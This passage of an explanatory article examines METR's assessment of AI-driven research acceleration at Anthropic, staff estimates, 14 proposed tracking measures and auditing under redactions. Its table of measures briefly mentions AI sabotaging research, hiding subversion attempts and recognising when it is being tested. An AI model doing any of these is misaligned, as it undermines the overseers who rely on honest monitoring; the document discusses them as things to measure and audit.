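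Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this is because either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper. But the newest unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend line, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

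The estimate alone doesn't show that AI caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. One employee thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

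"Twice as fast" and "not yet twice as fast" could both be right, partly because METR's main estimate compares the current pace of research with the past pace, while Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to research without it. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes research 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80% share, AI would make research about 1.2 times as fast if the pace had risen to 1.3, METR's low figure, and about 2.1 times as fast if it had risen to 3, METR's high figure.

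Anthropic's threshold also uses the pace of 2018–2024 as its baseline, while METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025. If progress was already faster in those later years, Anthropic could reach its threshold before its pace was double METR's baseline.

Staff gave much higher figures than any of these estimates. In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Many of those ideas will fail, and the successful ones still have to wait for computing time.

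### Fourteen proposed measures

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures for tracking how far AI automates AI research and what follows from it. They also judged how sensitive each would be for a company to share:

| Measure | Main weakness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tests | Tests are tidier than real work | Low |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Expensive, and depends on the people's skill | Low to moderate |
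| How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise that they are in a test | Low to moderate |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Doesn't identify the cause of a gain | Low to moderate |
| Staff estimates of AI's help | Subjective | Low |
| AI's role in major decisions | Subjective, and staff may play it down | High |
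| How researchers spend their time | Misses thinking done away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Some defects escape notice | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | AI may hide them | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Also depends on funding and strategy | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computing | Also depends on customers' demand | High |
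| Computing as a share of research spending | Also depends on chip prices | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |

Companies most readily publish test scores and staff estimates, the two measures with low sensitivity, but neither shows how much research AI does. Data on computing and on major decisions would reveal more, but companies have more reason to keep them private. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Anthropic's September post is partly in line with these proposals. It reports how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing, as well as the share of research that Claude leads.

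Even a full set of measures could be misleading about how fast research is progressing. Suppose AI takes over nine of the ten steps in a research process, but people still do the tenth, which holds up the rest. The measures would show extensive automation, though progress might be only slightly faster. Once AI takes over the last step, progress could accelerate sharply while the measures rise only a little. Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

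### What an auditor could see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

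Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A description of which training methods work, or how much computing each one needs, could save a competitor months, and faster competitors might make AI development more dangerous. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular one was necessary. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still thinks readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should.

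An auditor can check a good deal without revealing a company's methods. METR saw scores for unreleased models, training measurements, computing data and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which matters because a model can speed up research long before its release. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

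Auditors could examine the other figures in similar ways:

- For the share of code, they could run the attribution software on a random sample of changes and ask the engineers who wrote each one.
- For the 26%, they could see the raters' instructions and regrade a random sample of the work by hand. With 200 pieces of work, the standard error would be about three percentage points.
- For staff surveys, they could see the exact questions, the response rate and the individual answers without names.
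- For the effect of AI on speed, they could assign comparable jobs at random to staff with and without AI. The company would have to publish only the ratio of the times.

Such an audit still depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, though the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be an improvement if the evaluators reach their conclusions separately, because readers could then compare several judgments of evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz supports a stronger measure, proposed by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which the US Congress would subpoena the full report from Anthropic.
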